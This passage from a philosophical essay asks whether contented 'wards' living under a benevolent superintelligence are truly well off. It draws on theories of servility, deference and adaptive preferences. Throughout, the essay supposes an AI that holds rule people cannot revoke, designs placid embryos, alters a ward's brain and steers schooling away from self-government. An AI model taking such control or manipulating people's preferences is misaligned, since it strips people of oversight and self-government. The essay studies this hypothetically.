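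Nussbaum calls her list a proposal that others may challenge, but she says the quality of the arguments matters, not the number of supporters. A superintelligence would presumably argue better than anyone, so by this standard it might be the best author of the list. Sen's emphasis on public discussion gives people a reason to object to its list even if the list is correct. In *Introducing the Capabilities Approach*, Levine similarly complains that in Nussbaum's sentences the government usually acts and the people are acted on. He would say people have an obligation to secure one another's capabilities. The ward society supports his complaint, because a superintelligence could do nearly everything Nussbaum asks of a government while the people did nothing for one another.

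### How adaptation can return

One attraction of measuring capabilities is that it can show that a person lacks food or schooling even if she has learned to expect little. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns argues in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that adaptation can still distort the assessment in two ways. If people choose democratically which capabilities to measure, those with low expectations may leave out something they could have had. People may also pass up an opportunity because they believe it is not for them, and an observer who respects their choices will then mistake low expectations for a free decision.

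Some evidence of the second problem comes from Tania Burchardt's analysis of a study of people born in Britain in 1970. She found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education did so. However, David Clark, writing about development studies, found only limited support for the claim that people adapt to deprivation. Robeyns also cites Serene Khader's warning that outsiders may mistake a sensible trade-off for adaptation, or fail to recognize a good life in an unfamiliar culture.

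If born wards wrote the list of capabilities themselves, they might include music and sailing and never think of political control. Nussbaum's list avoids this because it does not depend on what they currently want, but that is also why Sen and Sugden are wary of lists like hers. Giving the wards more say reduces the experts' power but increases the influence of the wards' upbringing on the result.

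A ready-made list does not solve the second problem. Suppose the superintelligence gave born wards a real vote and hardly any of them used it. They might have low expectations, or they might sensibly prefer to do something else, such as sailing. A method like Burchardt's could help. If wards whose schools had taught them about self-government voted much more often than others, upbringing would be part of the explanation. But we could not tell from the comparison which group had chosen better.

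### Preferences that a machine has induced

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026), of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, applies the capability approach to economies transformed by AI. Ruan argues that people's choices become weaker evidence of their welfare when an AI system shapes the wants it satisfies. A platform may learn which emotions keep people engaged, or make it psychologically hard to leave. Ruan associates flourishing with informed commitments that people endorse on reflection and can revise, which is different from satisfying a preference that the system has induced.

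Ruan therefore asks whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can change their goals, and take part in governing the systems that shape their choices. The paper sets minimum standards for agency, and other benefits cannot compensate for falling below them. The more an AI system influences people's preferences, the stronger the safeguards must be, including independent measures of well-being.

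The wards have plenty of options and can refuse a concert or a boat trip. They cannot leave the superintelligence's rule or take part in governing. Whether they can revise their ends depends on whether the superintelligence would let them come to want self-government. Under Ruan's theory, the ward society would therefore be unacceptable despite its average of 9.

The paper is conceptual and offers no data on how people fare under such systems. It also assumes that agency is part of value, so it gives welfarists little reason to accept that wards who don't miss self-government are worse off. The demand for an exit should also appeal to welfarists, since an exit would show what people choose when they have an alternative. Suppose the superintelligence set aside a well-supplied island, promised never to interfere there, and let any ward move there or come back. If most of those who tried the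 island returned after a few years, that would be better evidence in favor of life under the superintelligence than the survey is.

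## The case that servility is wrong however happy the servant

A ward who tried the island might have come back because she missed the concerts or the medicine, or because she thought that someone like her shouldn't make decisions. Many people would find the second reason troubling even if she was happier afterwards. The philosopher Thomas Hill tried to explain why in *Servility and self-respect* (1991), first published in 1973. He asks how servility can be as much a vice as arrogance when servile people sacrifice only their own interests.

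### Hill's three characters

The Uncle Tom in Hill's essay is a black man who steps aside for white men, says nothing when less qualified whites take his job, and gratefully accepts whatever his employers give him. He believes that others owe him less because he is black, and is not putting on an act to stay safe. The nickname reflects a later stereotype. *Introduction for Uncle Tom* notes that Harriet Beecher Stowe presented the hero of her novel as self-respecting and dignified.

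The Self-Deprecator has done badly in life and knows it. He judges his abilities accurately but concludes that he has earned nothing and that even strangers may treat him as they please.

The Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city so that he can have a more attractive job. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy, and proud to serve him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* adds that she thinks women's proper role is to serve their husbands, though she does not think women are less capable than men.

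The wife is happy, so unhappiness cannot be what is wrong in all three cases. Servility often leads to misery or exploitation, and a utilitarian might say it usually does. But the wife's household may be happier than one in which the couple argue about whose job matters more, and it would be odd if that made her servility unobjectionable. Wasted talent cannot be what is wrong in all three cases either, because the Self-Deprecator has no great talents to waste.

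Hill answers that each of them fails to understand or properly value their own moral rights. The Uncle Tom does not realise that he has the same rights as white people. The Self-Deprecator thinks he has forfeited his rights by failing, although people do not have to earn their basic rights. The wife misunderstands what it means to waive hers. A woman can give way to her husband over where to live, just as a lender can forgive a debt. But a lender who does not know he is owed money has not forgiven the debt, and the wife has not waived her right if she gives way because she thinks it is not her place to insist.

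People can also be servile when they know their rights but care too little about them, like a waiter who puts up with daily insults for slightly larger tips. But Hill does not think everyone who submits is servile. A black man who bowed to white people to feed his children might have known that he deserved better.

In a later essay, *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill says that this account may still explain his three characters but does not cover every lack of self-respect. People can also respect themselves, or fail to, for what they have made of their lives. He imagines a gifted painter who understands his rights but falls below his own standards by cynically altering a masterpiece to please buyers. A ward could avoid this failing. Ines may hold herself to very high standards as a cellist and never wonder whether she has a right to a say in the laws.

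### Whether people can owe themselves self-respect

Hill draws on Kant, who thought that every person has a dignity that does not depend on rank or talent, and has duties to herself as well as to others. Kant remarks that someone who makes himself a worm cannot complain when people step on him. In Hill's version, morality gives everyone a place in a system of rights and duties, and anyone who respects the system should respect her own place in it. Similarly, the treasurer of a club may decline her salary, but she should not falsify the accounts to show that the club never owed her one.

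The idea of a duty to oneself faces a well-known objection, which the philosopher Marcus Singer pressed in 1959. Applied to Ines, it runs as follows:

1. If Ines owes herself self-respect, she has a right against herself to receive it.
2. Anyone who holds a right can release the other party from the duty.
3. So Ines can release herself whenever she likes.
4. Nobody is bound by a duty that she can cancel at will.
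5. So Ines does not owe herself self-respect.

Hill grants that it seems absurd to say a person could violate her own rights or owe herself a debt of gratitude. He suspects that the classic defenders of duties to oneself meant something different, which amounts to rejecting premise 1. The treasurer's duty to keep honest accounts is not a debt to herself, even when the entry concerns her own pay. If the duty of self-respect is like this, it concerns Ines but is not owed to her, so she cannot cancel it.

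Premise 2 is also doubtful. Hill thinks nobody can give up the right to some minimum of respect, much as Nussbaum would ban slavery even for people who had agreed to it. People also have to know about a right before they can waive it. A first-generation ward who understood exactly what she was giving up might be able to waive her right to govern herself, but a ward born into the arrangement who had never heard that she might have such a right could not have waived it.

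A welfarist can accept all this and still ask why a mistake about one's own standing is a moral fault if nobody's life is worse for it. Part of the answer is that such mistakes rarely concern only one person. If the Uncle Tom believes that others owe him less because he is black, he must believe the same about his children. A ward who thinks that humans count for less than the superintelligence looks down on ten million people. But the Self-Deprecator looks down only on himself, so in his case Hill has to rely on the Kantian claim that people should respect moral requirements even when they are the only ones who benefit. A welfarist will reject that claim and say the Self-Deprecator has made an unfortunate mistake but has done nothing wrong.

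### Carol Hay's duty to resist

The philosopher Carol Hay goes further than Hill and argues that oppressed people have a duty to resist their own oppression. Smith (2020) sets out and criticises her argument in *The Morality of Resisting Oppression*. Hay says oppression damages women's ability to reason about what to do. It can lead them to believe falsehoods about themselves, deprive them of the resources to pursue worthwhile aims, or weaken their will. Kant thought people must respect their own rational nature, and Hay concludes that women have a duty to protect theirs.

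Hay calls this an imperfect duty, meaning that a woman must adopt the aim but has some choice about how to pursue it. She might confront a man who harasses her, report him, or campaign. If these would be dangerous or useless, it may be enough for her to recognise that something is wrong and that she deserves better, which Hay calls "profoundly better than nothing". But Hay does not think women may always choose the safe option, because patriarchy would then never end.

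Smith objects that the women whom oppression has hurt most may be unable even to recognize the injustice. A rich, educated woman who walks past six wolf-whistling builders in the dark meets Hay's standard if she knows that they are treating her unjustly, but a poor woman in rural India who has never learned to see her situation as unjust does not. Hay says that a woman who doesn't know she is oppressed is not to blame, but has still failed in a duty. Smith finds this unacceptable, partly because people can't have a duty to do what they are unable to do. She prefers to say that victims have moral reasons to resist, which become a duty only if they outweigh the reasons not to. She also complains that Hay puts the burden on the wrong person, because the harasser has failed to respect the woman, and she does not disrespect herself merely by ignoring him.

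Born wards are in a similar position to the woman in India if the superintelligence's schools never taught them that people might govern themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cynthia Stark thinks Kant's standard is too harsh for people whose whole identity conflicts with seeing themselves as persons of equal worth. *The Deferential Wife Revisited* (2010) is stricter and rejects two arguments that people's circumstances excuse their servility. It seems more reasonable to blame the schools than the born wards. First-generation wards have less excuse because they grew up as citizens.

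Hay's argument applies to wards only if the superintelligence's rule damages their ability to reason. Wards who plan sailing races and argue about music may reason as well as anyone, though they might get worse at judging taxes or wars because they never have to. If they do have a duty to resist, it is not very demanding. Open resistance would achieve little, because wards have no way to remove the superintelligence. A first-generation ward could meet Hay's minimum by thinking that people ought to have a say and telling her friends so, and still rate her life 9 out of 10.

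### Relying on a better judge

Not all deference is servile. Garnett (2023), in *Ghost-Written Lives*, distinguishes deferring to someone's judgement from deferring to her will. Suppose your doctor tells you to take medicine X and then leaves the room. On her screen you see an email in which she says that she hates you, that X will harm you, and that Y would be best for your condition. If you are deferring to her judgement, you will take Y.

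Garnett uses "practical deference" to mean treating another person's wish as an especially weighty reason to carry it out, whatever the wish is. The Deferential Wife buys a dress because her husband wants her to, and if he wanted a different dress, she would have just as strong a reason to buy that one. Similarly, if a robber told his victim to stand on one leg instead of handing over her purse, she would have equally good reason to do that. But the robber creates his victim's reason by threatening her, while the wife defers without being threatened.

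When Ines takes the medicine the superintelligence recommends, she is usually deferring to its judgement, which is no more servile than believing a weather forecast. It can be hard to tell this from deferring to its will, because a benevolent superintelligence wants whatever it judges best for her. Garnett warns that people can hide their deference, even from themselves, by finding independent reasons for whatever the other person wants. He suggests watching how someone responds to reasons over time. The superintelligence could tell Ines that teaching would suit her better than farming, but that it would like her to farm anyway. If she became a farmer only because it wanted her to, she would be deferring to its will.

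Moral advice is a harder case, because people seem to need their own judgement to act with integrity. In a 1985 reply to Hill, Marilyn Friedman argued that the wife's main fault is taking her husband's wishes as given and never assessing them by her own principles, which makes her an accomplice in whatever he is trying to do. In another reply that year, Marcia Baron faulted the wife for not critically examining her reasons for deferring. On Baron's view, a ward who had considered the superintelligence's record and found it excellent would be in a better position than one who had never thought about it. Friedman's objection would still apply if the first ward then stopped judging what it asked of her. Suppose it asked Ines to read a neighbour's private letters. She could ask it to explain and then decide whether she agreed. If she obeyed without asking, she might do the right thing, since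 the superintelligence is benevolent, but she would have obeyed even if it were not.

### Where a ward would cross the line

A ward could most easily come to resemble Hill's Self-Deprecator. The Uncle Tom is wrong to think white people his superiors, but the superintelligence really is cleverer than Ines, and perhaps kinder too. She can admit this without being servile. She makes the Self-Deprecator's mistake if she concludes that her interests therefore count for less, because her toothache matters as much as it would if she were cleverer. A ward who thinks the combined interests of a billion digital minds outweigh her own is not making this mistake, since she may still count herself equal to each of them.

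In *Self-respect and the Stepford Wives*, McKinnon (1997) argues that whether serving someone is subservient depends on the person's motive. She compares the footballer Eric Cantona with the wives in the film, who excel at cooking, cleaning and pleasing their husbands. In the film they are robots, but McKinnon imagines them as women who succeed at everything they value. Without ranking football above housework, she worries that the wives probably serve their husbands mainly because they think the husbands are worth more than they are, which she calls subservience. If they kept house well but did not care what their husbands told them to do, they would not be subservient, at least in their housework. Cantona would have the same problem as the wives, however successful he was, if he played mainly to please a dominant wife.

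Hill, McKinnon and Garnett would therefore disagree about some wards:

| What Ines does | Hill | McKinnon | Garnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the superintelligence's medical advice because it knows more | Not servile | Not subservient | Not deferential |
| Plays whatever it wants to hear because she thinks it is worth more than she is | Servile | Subservient | Deferential |
| Knows she is nobody's inferior, but lets its wishes decide her career because she likes obeying | Servile only if she undervalues her rights | Not subservient | Deferential |
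| Thinks she is worth less than it is, but ignores its wishes | Lacks self-respect | Not subservient | Not deferential |

The ward who likes obeying is the hardest case, because she has made no mistake about her worth and may have thought carefully about her choice. Garnett compares her kind of life to that of a woman who has always dreamed of being a soldier, enlists freely, and then has to follow orders. The soldier has chosen her life, but she makes fewer of her own choices within it. In another example, a young man who wants to be an architect takes over the family farm because he thinks a son should defer to his father's wishes. He never decides that this was wrong, though he often thinks about the buildings he would have designed.

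Garnett says that a willingly servile person is only partly the author of her life, which he calls "ghost-written". A novelist who chooses to let someone else supply the plot is likewise less fully the author than if she had made it up herself. Theories of autonomy that look only at how a person came to want such a life have trouble explaining what it lacks. Garnett's explanation is that someone else is ruling her, even if she has freely allowed it.

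This objection differs from Hill's. Garnett assumes that directing one's own life is part of what makes it go well, so he thinks a deferential person is worse off in at least one respect, though her life may still be better overall than that of someone who defers to nobody. A welfarist who believes in an objective list can agree with all of this, but a hedonist will say that the farmer is worse off only if he minds.

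A ward could go further and stop forming aims. *The Abnegated Self* discusses people who do more than defer, and seem to transfer their agency to someone or something else. Ines would be doing this if she asked the superintelligence every morning what she should want that day. Her days might be very pleasant, but she would have no wishes of her own for the superintelligence to consult, so it could no longer help her live as she wanted to.

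### The ward, the carer and the arrangement

Hill mainly criticises an attitude, and people can be wards without having it. Ines could know her own worth and choose her own aims, yet still have no way to dismiss the superintelligence. Sparrow would say that it dominates her however much she respects herself. Conversely, Garnett imagines a deferential wife whose husband has no power to coerce her, and Sparrow would need a different objection to that marriage. Curing every ward of servility would therefore not answer Sparrow's objection. Nor would servility end if every ward had a vote, because a ward who treated the superintelligence's wishes as commands would vote as it wished.

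A superintelligence is open to criticism if it makes the people in its care servile. Garnett argues that anyone who makes another person deferential, deliberately or through negligence, harms her and acts wrongly unless there is a good enough justification. His examples include teaching daughters to defer to men and the children of colonial subjects to defer to their rulers. A superintelligence that runs every school has more influence than any parent, and one that selects placid embryos has more still. To avoid this criticism, it would have to teach children that they are nobody's inferiors, give reasons instead of orders, and sometimes refuse to choose for people who want it to. The dissertation *Deep Deference, Autonomy, and The Deferential Wife* recommends helping deferential people by asking them to justify their choices in conversation. Other wards might do this better than the superintelligence,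 because a ward used to agreeing with it would probably agree with it in these conversations too.

The ward society lacks some of what is wrong in unequal marriages. Garnett describes a Doting Wife who cares about her husband's interests, not merely his wishes, so she refuses to support his smoking. He does not think her love makes her less autonomous. The marriage is unjust because both spouses look after his interests and neither looks after hers. Ines's interests are not neglected in this way, because both she and the superintelligence look after them.

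The arrangement itself is open to objection if people tend to become servile when they live under a ruler they cannot dismiss. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer might depend a great deal on how the ruler behaves. The arrangement is also open to objection if people have a basic right to govern themselves, but Hill's argument does not establish that right. He starts from the claim that human beings have equal basic rights, and the wards all have the same rights. If self-government is not among the rights people should have, a ward who does not miss it has not misunderstood her rights, and she can be contented with her position and fully self-respecting.

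If the right is among them, a ward who properly valued it could still enjoy her life, as many campaigners for women's suffrage presumably did while they demanded the vote, but she would mind being a ward. Wards who did not mind would either not know they had the right or not care about it enough, which is what Hill means by servility. The contentment reply would then rely on the wards whose attitude is most worrying.

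## How to tell a deformed preference from an authentic one

A ward who says she does not mind having no vote may be telling us what she wants, or repeating what someone taught her to want. Welfarists have their own reason to care which it is. *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) uses "authentic" for exactly those preferences whose satisfaction makes a person's life go better. In this sense, satisfying a ward's inauthentic preference does not make her better off.

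Philosophers have proposed two kinds of test. A procedural test is based on how the person formed the preference, or on whether it would survive reflection, regardless of its content. A substantive test is based at least partly on the preference's content or on the person's attitude to her own worth.

Three wards will help us compare the tests. Marta, from the first generation, voted in elections for twenty years, studied the case for and against handing power to the superintelligence, and voted for the handover. Ines, the cellist, was born a ward. Theo is a designed ward: the superintelligence chose his embryo for its placid temperament and later adjusted his brain so that he is never interested in who rules. All three rate their lives 9 and would rather let the superintelligence make the laws.

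### Approving of one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's procedural test relies on people's desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and wish he didn't, so the craving moves him even though he doesn't endorse it. For Frankfurt, a preference is a person's own when she identifies with it wholeheartedly. Marta is glad that she no longer cares about elections, so she passes the test, and so do Ines and Theo.

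Theo's result is hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes the standard objection, in which a hypnotist gives someone a complete set of attitudes, including approval of her new desires. She passes Frankfurt's test because it depends only on how her attitudes fit together now.

Marilyn Friedman gives an example in which a person's judgment of her own desires is suspect. A wife does not want to wash the dishes, but she grew up believing that she should have only obedient desires, so she disapproves of her own reluctance. The reluctance may well be more truly hers than the disapproval. Someone born into a superintelligence's care who sometimes wished for a vote, and then scolded herself for ingratitude, would be in a similar position.

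John Christman judges whether a desire is authentic by how it developed. In his 1991 version, a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. He later required that she not be alienated from the desire, meaning that she would not judge it badly or feel repelled by it if she thought critically about its history. He also requires that she be competent to reflect.

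Suppose Ines learns that her school spent four years on music and one afternoon on self-government. She passes the test if she isn't bothered, and fails if she feels cheated and starts to see her lack of interest in politics as something her teachers did to her.

Paul Benson objected to the 1991 version with the example of an eighteen-year-old student who has good marks and plenty of friends but feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair and cosmetics. Benson thinks the fashion industry's standards are so ingrained in her that she would not have resisted them even if she had been aware of absorbing them. The same could be true of Ines, because children learn what to object to from the people who teach them everything else.

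### Influences that work only in secret

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, considers what explains the preference. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge the thing valuable if she reflects on it, even if she never does. Her reflection must also be independent, and covert influence prevents this. An influence is covert if it can explain what she wants only while it stays hidden from her.

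His main example comes from Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and some of the audience buy ice cream in the interval, believing they simply fancy it. If someone tells them about the frames, they may still want it, but the explanation will have changed. Either they now have other reasons for wanting it, or they regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Likewise, the fox cannot go on thinking the grapes are sour once he knows he thinks so only because they are out of reach.

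Many unconscious influences are not covert. Nobody decides to become hungry, but a person who learns how hunger works still gets hungry. Colburn also does not object to people deliberately changing their own desires. Suppose Marta missed politics after the handover and asked the superintelligence to stop her missing it, using some method she would not notice. Colburn allows a covert method as long as the person's decision to use it is not covert.

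Ines's result depends on what her teachers did. If they showed her the superintelligence's record on disease and crime, she can say that this is why she trusts it and keep trusting it. If they gave the children cake whenever they mentioned the superintelligence, and her warm feelings come from the cake, she could no longer mistake those feelings for gratitude once she knew this.

Theo is harder to classify. If he believes he found politics pointless by thinking about it, when the adjustment to his brain was the whole cause, the influence is covert. But the superintelligence could tell him that it made him so that politics would bore him. He might have no interest in this either, and the adjustment would still work. Read literally, the definition would then make the influence no more covert than an inherited sweet tooth. In 2011 Colburn presented the absence of covert influence as only one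 requirement of independence, so he could have added another that Theo fails. His 2015 chapter makes it the only requirement of authenticity, which seems to make Theo's preference authentic.

### Being ready to answer

Andrea Westlund's test is whether a person is disposed to answer criticism. She imagines two women in a fundamentalist community who both accept a subordinate position. One is prepared to listen to critics and respond, even if they never persuade her, and the other is not. Westlund thinks only the first is self-governing, and the test does not depend on which conclusion a person reaches.

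Marta has been arguing about the handover for decades and passes easily. Ines passes if she treats a challenge from Marta as one she has to answer herself. If she could say only that the superintelligence thinks the arrangement is best, she would be deferring to it for an answer, as Westlund expects the deferential wife to defer to her husband when asked about her marriage. Theo fails because he changes the subject.

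Critics think this test is too easy to pass. Benson's student could defend the fashion industry's standards fluently, because people who have fully absorbed a set of norms are often good at explaining them. A superintelligence could also have made Theo an enthusiastic debater.

### Content, self-worth and flourishing

On a strong substantive test, nobody can autonomously prefer slavery or subservience, however they came to want it. Susan Babbitt argues for such a test by imagining that the deferential wife has full information, reasons well and vividly imagines the consequences of each choice. Babbitt thinks the wife would still choose to defer, because she sees being inferior to men as part of who she is, and this sense of herself would have to change before she could choose what is in her interest. If Babbitt is right, idealizing the wife's preferences will not correct her wish to defer,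 but we can still judge that wish non-autonomous by a strong substantive test, because it is a wish for subservience.

Marta's careful decision makes no difference to a strong test. She, Ines and Theo all want a ruler they cannot dismiss, so they all pass or all fail depending on whether that preference is subservient. Whether it is subservient is not obvious, because the wards run their private lives and nobody uses them as servants.

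Weaker substantive tests allow any preference but require a person to have a sense of her own worth. In another of Benson's examples, an excitable and passionate woman is married to a doctor who treats her temperament as a mental illness. She trusts him, and the medical establishment agrees, so she loses confidence in herself although she can reason as well as ever. Benson thinks she is no longer fully autonomous because she does not regard herself as competent to answer for what she does. Carolyn McLeod argues that autonomy requires people to trust themselves, but only as far as their competence justifies. Ines can therefore pass while believing that the superintelligence knows far more about medicine and taxes than she does, but not if she concludes that she is unfit to run her own life.

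Serene Khader does not think that people with adaptive preferences necessarily lack autonomy. She appeals instead to basic flourishing. In her 2011 book on women's empowerment, a preference is adaptive in the worrying sense if it meets three conditions:

- It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
- She formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing.
- She would probably give it up if she examined it and conditions improved.

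Khader assumes that people generally want to flourish, so when someone seems to prefer going hungry, we have reason to suspect that their circumstances explain the preference.

The wards are healthy, busy and have friends, so their preferences are not deformed on this account unless basic flourishing includes a say in government. Even if it does, Theo's preference would not count as deformed, because he would keep it in any conditions. This is a strange result, because the superintelligence could then protect a preference from criticism by making it impossible to change.

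### Alternatives, injustice and power

Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, wants to criticise unjust conditions without denying that the people who live in them are authorities on their own good. She later developed a middle position, which requires that a person have adequate options but doesn't restrict which one she prefers. A woman can autonomously devote her life to her husband if she had adequate alternatives, but the same devotion is suspect if she had none. Marta passes this test because she could have kept her vote. Ines and Theo never had one, so they fail, assuming that adequate alternatives include some form of self-government.

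Enoch (2020) argues in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that an adaptive preference is not fully autonomous if injustice shaped it. He discusses a woman in a very patriarchal society who leaves herself malnourished so that her husband and children can eat more than they need, and who sincerely prefers this. A teenager who wanted to be a composer but comes to prefer philosophy after discovering her talent for it has also adapted, but nobody has wronged her. Marta passes Enoch's test if the handover was fair. Ines and Theo fail it if wardship violates their rights, but defenders and critics of wardship disagree about whether it does.

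Marina Oshana judges autonomy by a person's situation. To be autonomous, someone must have actual power over the important parts of her life, and approving of her situation does not give her that power. A feudal serf lacks it because his lord controls his everyday affairs, while a newly released prisoner can have it even if he would like to go back to prison. The wards have much more control than a serf, but their plans remain in force only because the superintelligence allows them, and they cannot change the rules. All three wards therefore probably fail Oshana's test.

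### The three wards compared

| Test | Marta, who chose care | Ines, born a ward | Theo, designed to be content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: wholehearted identification | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Christman: no alienation from the desire's history | Passes | Passes unless she resents her schooling | Passes if he does not mind being designed |
| Colburn: no influence that must stay hidden | Passes | Depends on how her teachers won her over | Passes only if the design would work openly |
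| Westlund: readiness to answer critics | Passes | Passes if she gives reasons of her own | Fails |
| Strong substantive: no preference for subservience | Fails if wardship is subservience | Fails if wardship is subservience | Fails if wardship is subservience |
| Weak substantive: sense of one's own worth | Passes | Passes if she trusts herself to run her life | Depends on the design |
| Khader: basic flourishing | Passes | Passes unless flourishing requires a say in government | Passes |
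| Terlazzo: adequate alternatives | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Enoch: not shaped by injustice | Passes if the handover was fair | Fails if wardship is unjust | Fails if wardship is unjust |
| Oshana: actual power over one's life | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Marta does well on every test that counts how she came to prefer wardship in her favor. She fails Oshana's test, which does not, but this failure does not show that her preference is deformed. Enoch distinguishes nonalienation, which means that a person's life fits her deep commitments, from sovereignty, which means that she has the last word. Marta may be fully nonalienated while having no sovereignty over the law. Oshana's test detects only this lack of sovereignty, which nobody disputes.

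Marta's choice also affected her later self. *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* discusses willing slaves and deferential housewives, and defends procedural conditions for autonomy that apply to a person's past, present and future. If Marta changes her mind at seventy, she will not be able to take back her vote, even though she will still be able to reflect as freely as she did when she cast it.

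Her neighbour Jonas voted against the handover, lost, and came to love being a ward. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone when judged from one time in his life and good when judged from another. Jonas at forty would have been horrified to learn how contented he would become, but at sixty he is grateful for it. His rating of 9 at sixty therefore does not settle whether he was wrong at forty.

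Ines's results depend largely on her education, which the survey doesn't cover. A researcher would have to look at what her teachers told her and what they left out, and watch what she does when someone challenges her.

Theo's case shows a weakness in any test of a person's state of mind. A superintelligence that knew the philosophers' tests could design a ward who approved of his desires, did not mind where they came from, thought himself anyone's equal and loved to argue. It could not give him a past in which he had alternatives, nor could it give him power over the laws while keeping all that power itself. It could give him a real vote and rely on him never to use it, but then he would no longer be a ward. Critics who worry about designed contentment therefore have good reason to ask about options and power, even though Oshana's test does little to show whether a preference is authentic.

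### Tainted reflection

Procedural tests are least reliable when the same upbringing has shaped both what a person wants and how she judges it. Susan Wolf describes JoJo, a sadistic tyrant's son who grows up sharing his father's values so completely that he approves of his own cruelty. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes a gay man in a religious community that abhors his sexuality. He comes to prefer relationships with women, then to prefer having that preference, and so on at every further level. The complete agreement among his preferences may be a sign of how deeply the community has affected him.

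Adding another level of reflection does not help. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains, if a person's judgement of her desires needs checking, so does the judgement used to check it, and there is no obvious place to stop.

Substantive tests escape this regress by using a standard that does not come from the person, but then someone has to choose the standard. A critic who says that nobody could authentically prefer wardship has assumed that wardship is bad, the same problem that the theory of adaptive preferences faced. People also seem able to make bad choices that are entirely their own, so critics of strong tests object more generally that these tests conflate ruling oneself with ruling oneself correctly.

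Enoch's test allows preferences of any kind and does not rely on the person's own reflection, but Pettigrew argues that it threatens to be circular. He imagines a society that offers women caring roles and men roles that reward self-interest. Women become moderately altruistic and men moderately self-centred, and everyone gets a life that suits them. Because the society satisfies everyone's preferences, whether it is oppressive depends partly on whether those preferences are deformed. But according to Enoch, whether they are deformed depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter, not merely that we could not discover it.

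The ward society is a system of this kind, especially if it contains many people like Theo. A critic could avoid the circularity by giving a separate argument based on rights, as Nussbaum does, but calling the wards' preferences deformed would then add little to that argument.

Pettigrew has since proposed looking at how much room an influence on someone's preferences leaves for their own agency. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), he describes Holt, who never wanted children but has one because of unjust pressure from society and a partner. Looking after the child makes Holt pay attention to it, games that once seemed dull come to seem a way to bond, and Holt comes to value being a parent. Although the pressure was unjust, Pettigrew thinks Holt could validly consent to having a second child. He contrasts this with a patient who agrees to dangerous surgery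 because everything in her society, from novels to school lessons, has taught her that a life without work is worthless. She may be free to make up her own mind, but she lacks access to other ways of thinking.

If Jonas came to love wardship by living as a ward and noticing what was good about it, he resembles Holt. If Ines's school left out everything that might have led her to question the superintelligence, she resembles the patient. The distinction is useful because the superintelligence could act on it by opening the libraries and letting first-generation wards teach. These changes would not help Theo, who could read every book in the library without taking an interest in the question.

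### Insulting the people one wants to help

Uma Narayan objects to treating women who accept restrictive customs as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". She describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion and wear veils in public. They say these customs limit their education and movement and make them dependent on men. They also value the modesty and propriety that the veil signifies, and the higher standing it gives them among Muslim women. They are weighing costs against benefits, as people elsewhere do when they choose a career or a marriage.

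Narayan counts a choice as autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without outright coercion. She especially wants to limit when a state may interfere in people's choices. Marta and Ines pass her test easily, and Theo passes unless the adjustment to his brain counts as an impairment. Other feminists think the test overlooks the subtler effects of oppression, which seldom causes serious impairment or involves outright coercion.

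*Disability and adaptive preference* (Barnes 2009) raises a related problem. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair says that her life is good and that she would not want a cure. Observers who attribute this to adaptation are probably assuming that her disability makes her life worse. But her testimony is some of the best evidence about whether it does, so they have rejected it because it conflicts with their assumption. Critics of wardship can make the same mistake with Ines. They need a reason to doubt her that does not assume wardship is bad for her, such as evidence that her teachers misled her.

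Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect that a state owes its citizens. Primary recognition respect means letting them live by their own convictions. Nussbaum's approach shows this respect because people may decline what a capability offers. Secondary recognition respect means treating citizens as authorities on their own good. Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences fails to show this second kind, because it implies that people who reject an item on her list of capabilities misunderstand what makes their lives human. A state can make rules that some citizens oppose without insulting them in this way. For example, the United States Constitution gives each state two senators, which settles how people will share power without implying anything about whose values are true.

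Other philosophers make the charge of disrespect more broadly, against any theory that denies the autonomy of people who reflect on their lives and accept a subordinate position. Christman says that denying a devout and thoughtful woman's autonomy is "tantamount to silencing" her voice. Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, replies that this charge gives no reason to reject substantive theories. Such a theory may well do someone an injustice if it is wrong about her, but we would first have to show that it is wrong. When a moral theory implies that someone who thinks herself good has acted badly, people usually ask whether the theory is true, not whether it is disrespectful.

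Daventry's reply seems right. If Ines's preference really is deformed, it is not an insult to think so, although it might be unkind to tell her. But the reply does not show that substantive theories are correct, and Barnes's problem about evidence remains. Some philosophers avoid the issue by claiming only that a person's satisfaction is a poor guide to what society owes her, which does not imply that she is irrational or a poor judge of her own life.

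### Whether adaptation is the problem

Perhaps the special defect these tests are meant to detect does not exist. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences which other philosophers compare to the fox's are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates the good ones from the bad by how the person appraises them. By this standard, Marta's preferences count as good, and Ines's probably do too, but it has the same difficulty with JoJo, who appraises his own values very highly.

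Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, also denies that Colburn has shown anything wrong with preferences formed through covert influence. Such influence can be harmless, as when a man doesn't realise that he is fond of a colleague because she reminds him of a favourite aunt, and believes he likes her for her wit. If he discovered the resemblance, he might have to explain his fondness differently, but it would be odd to say that the friendship had done nothing for him in the meantime.

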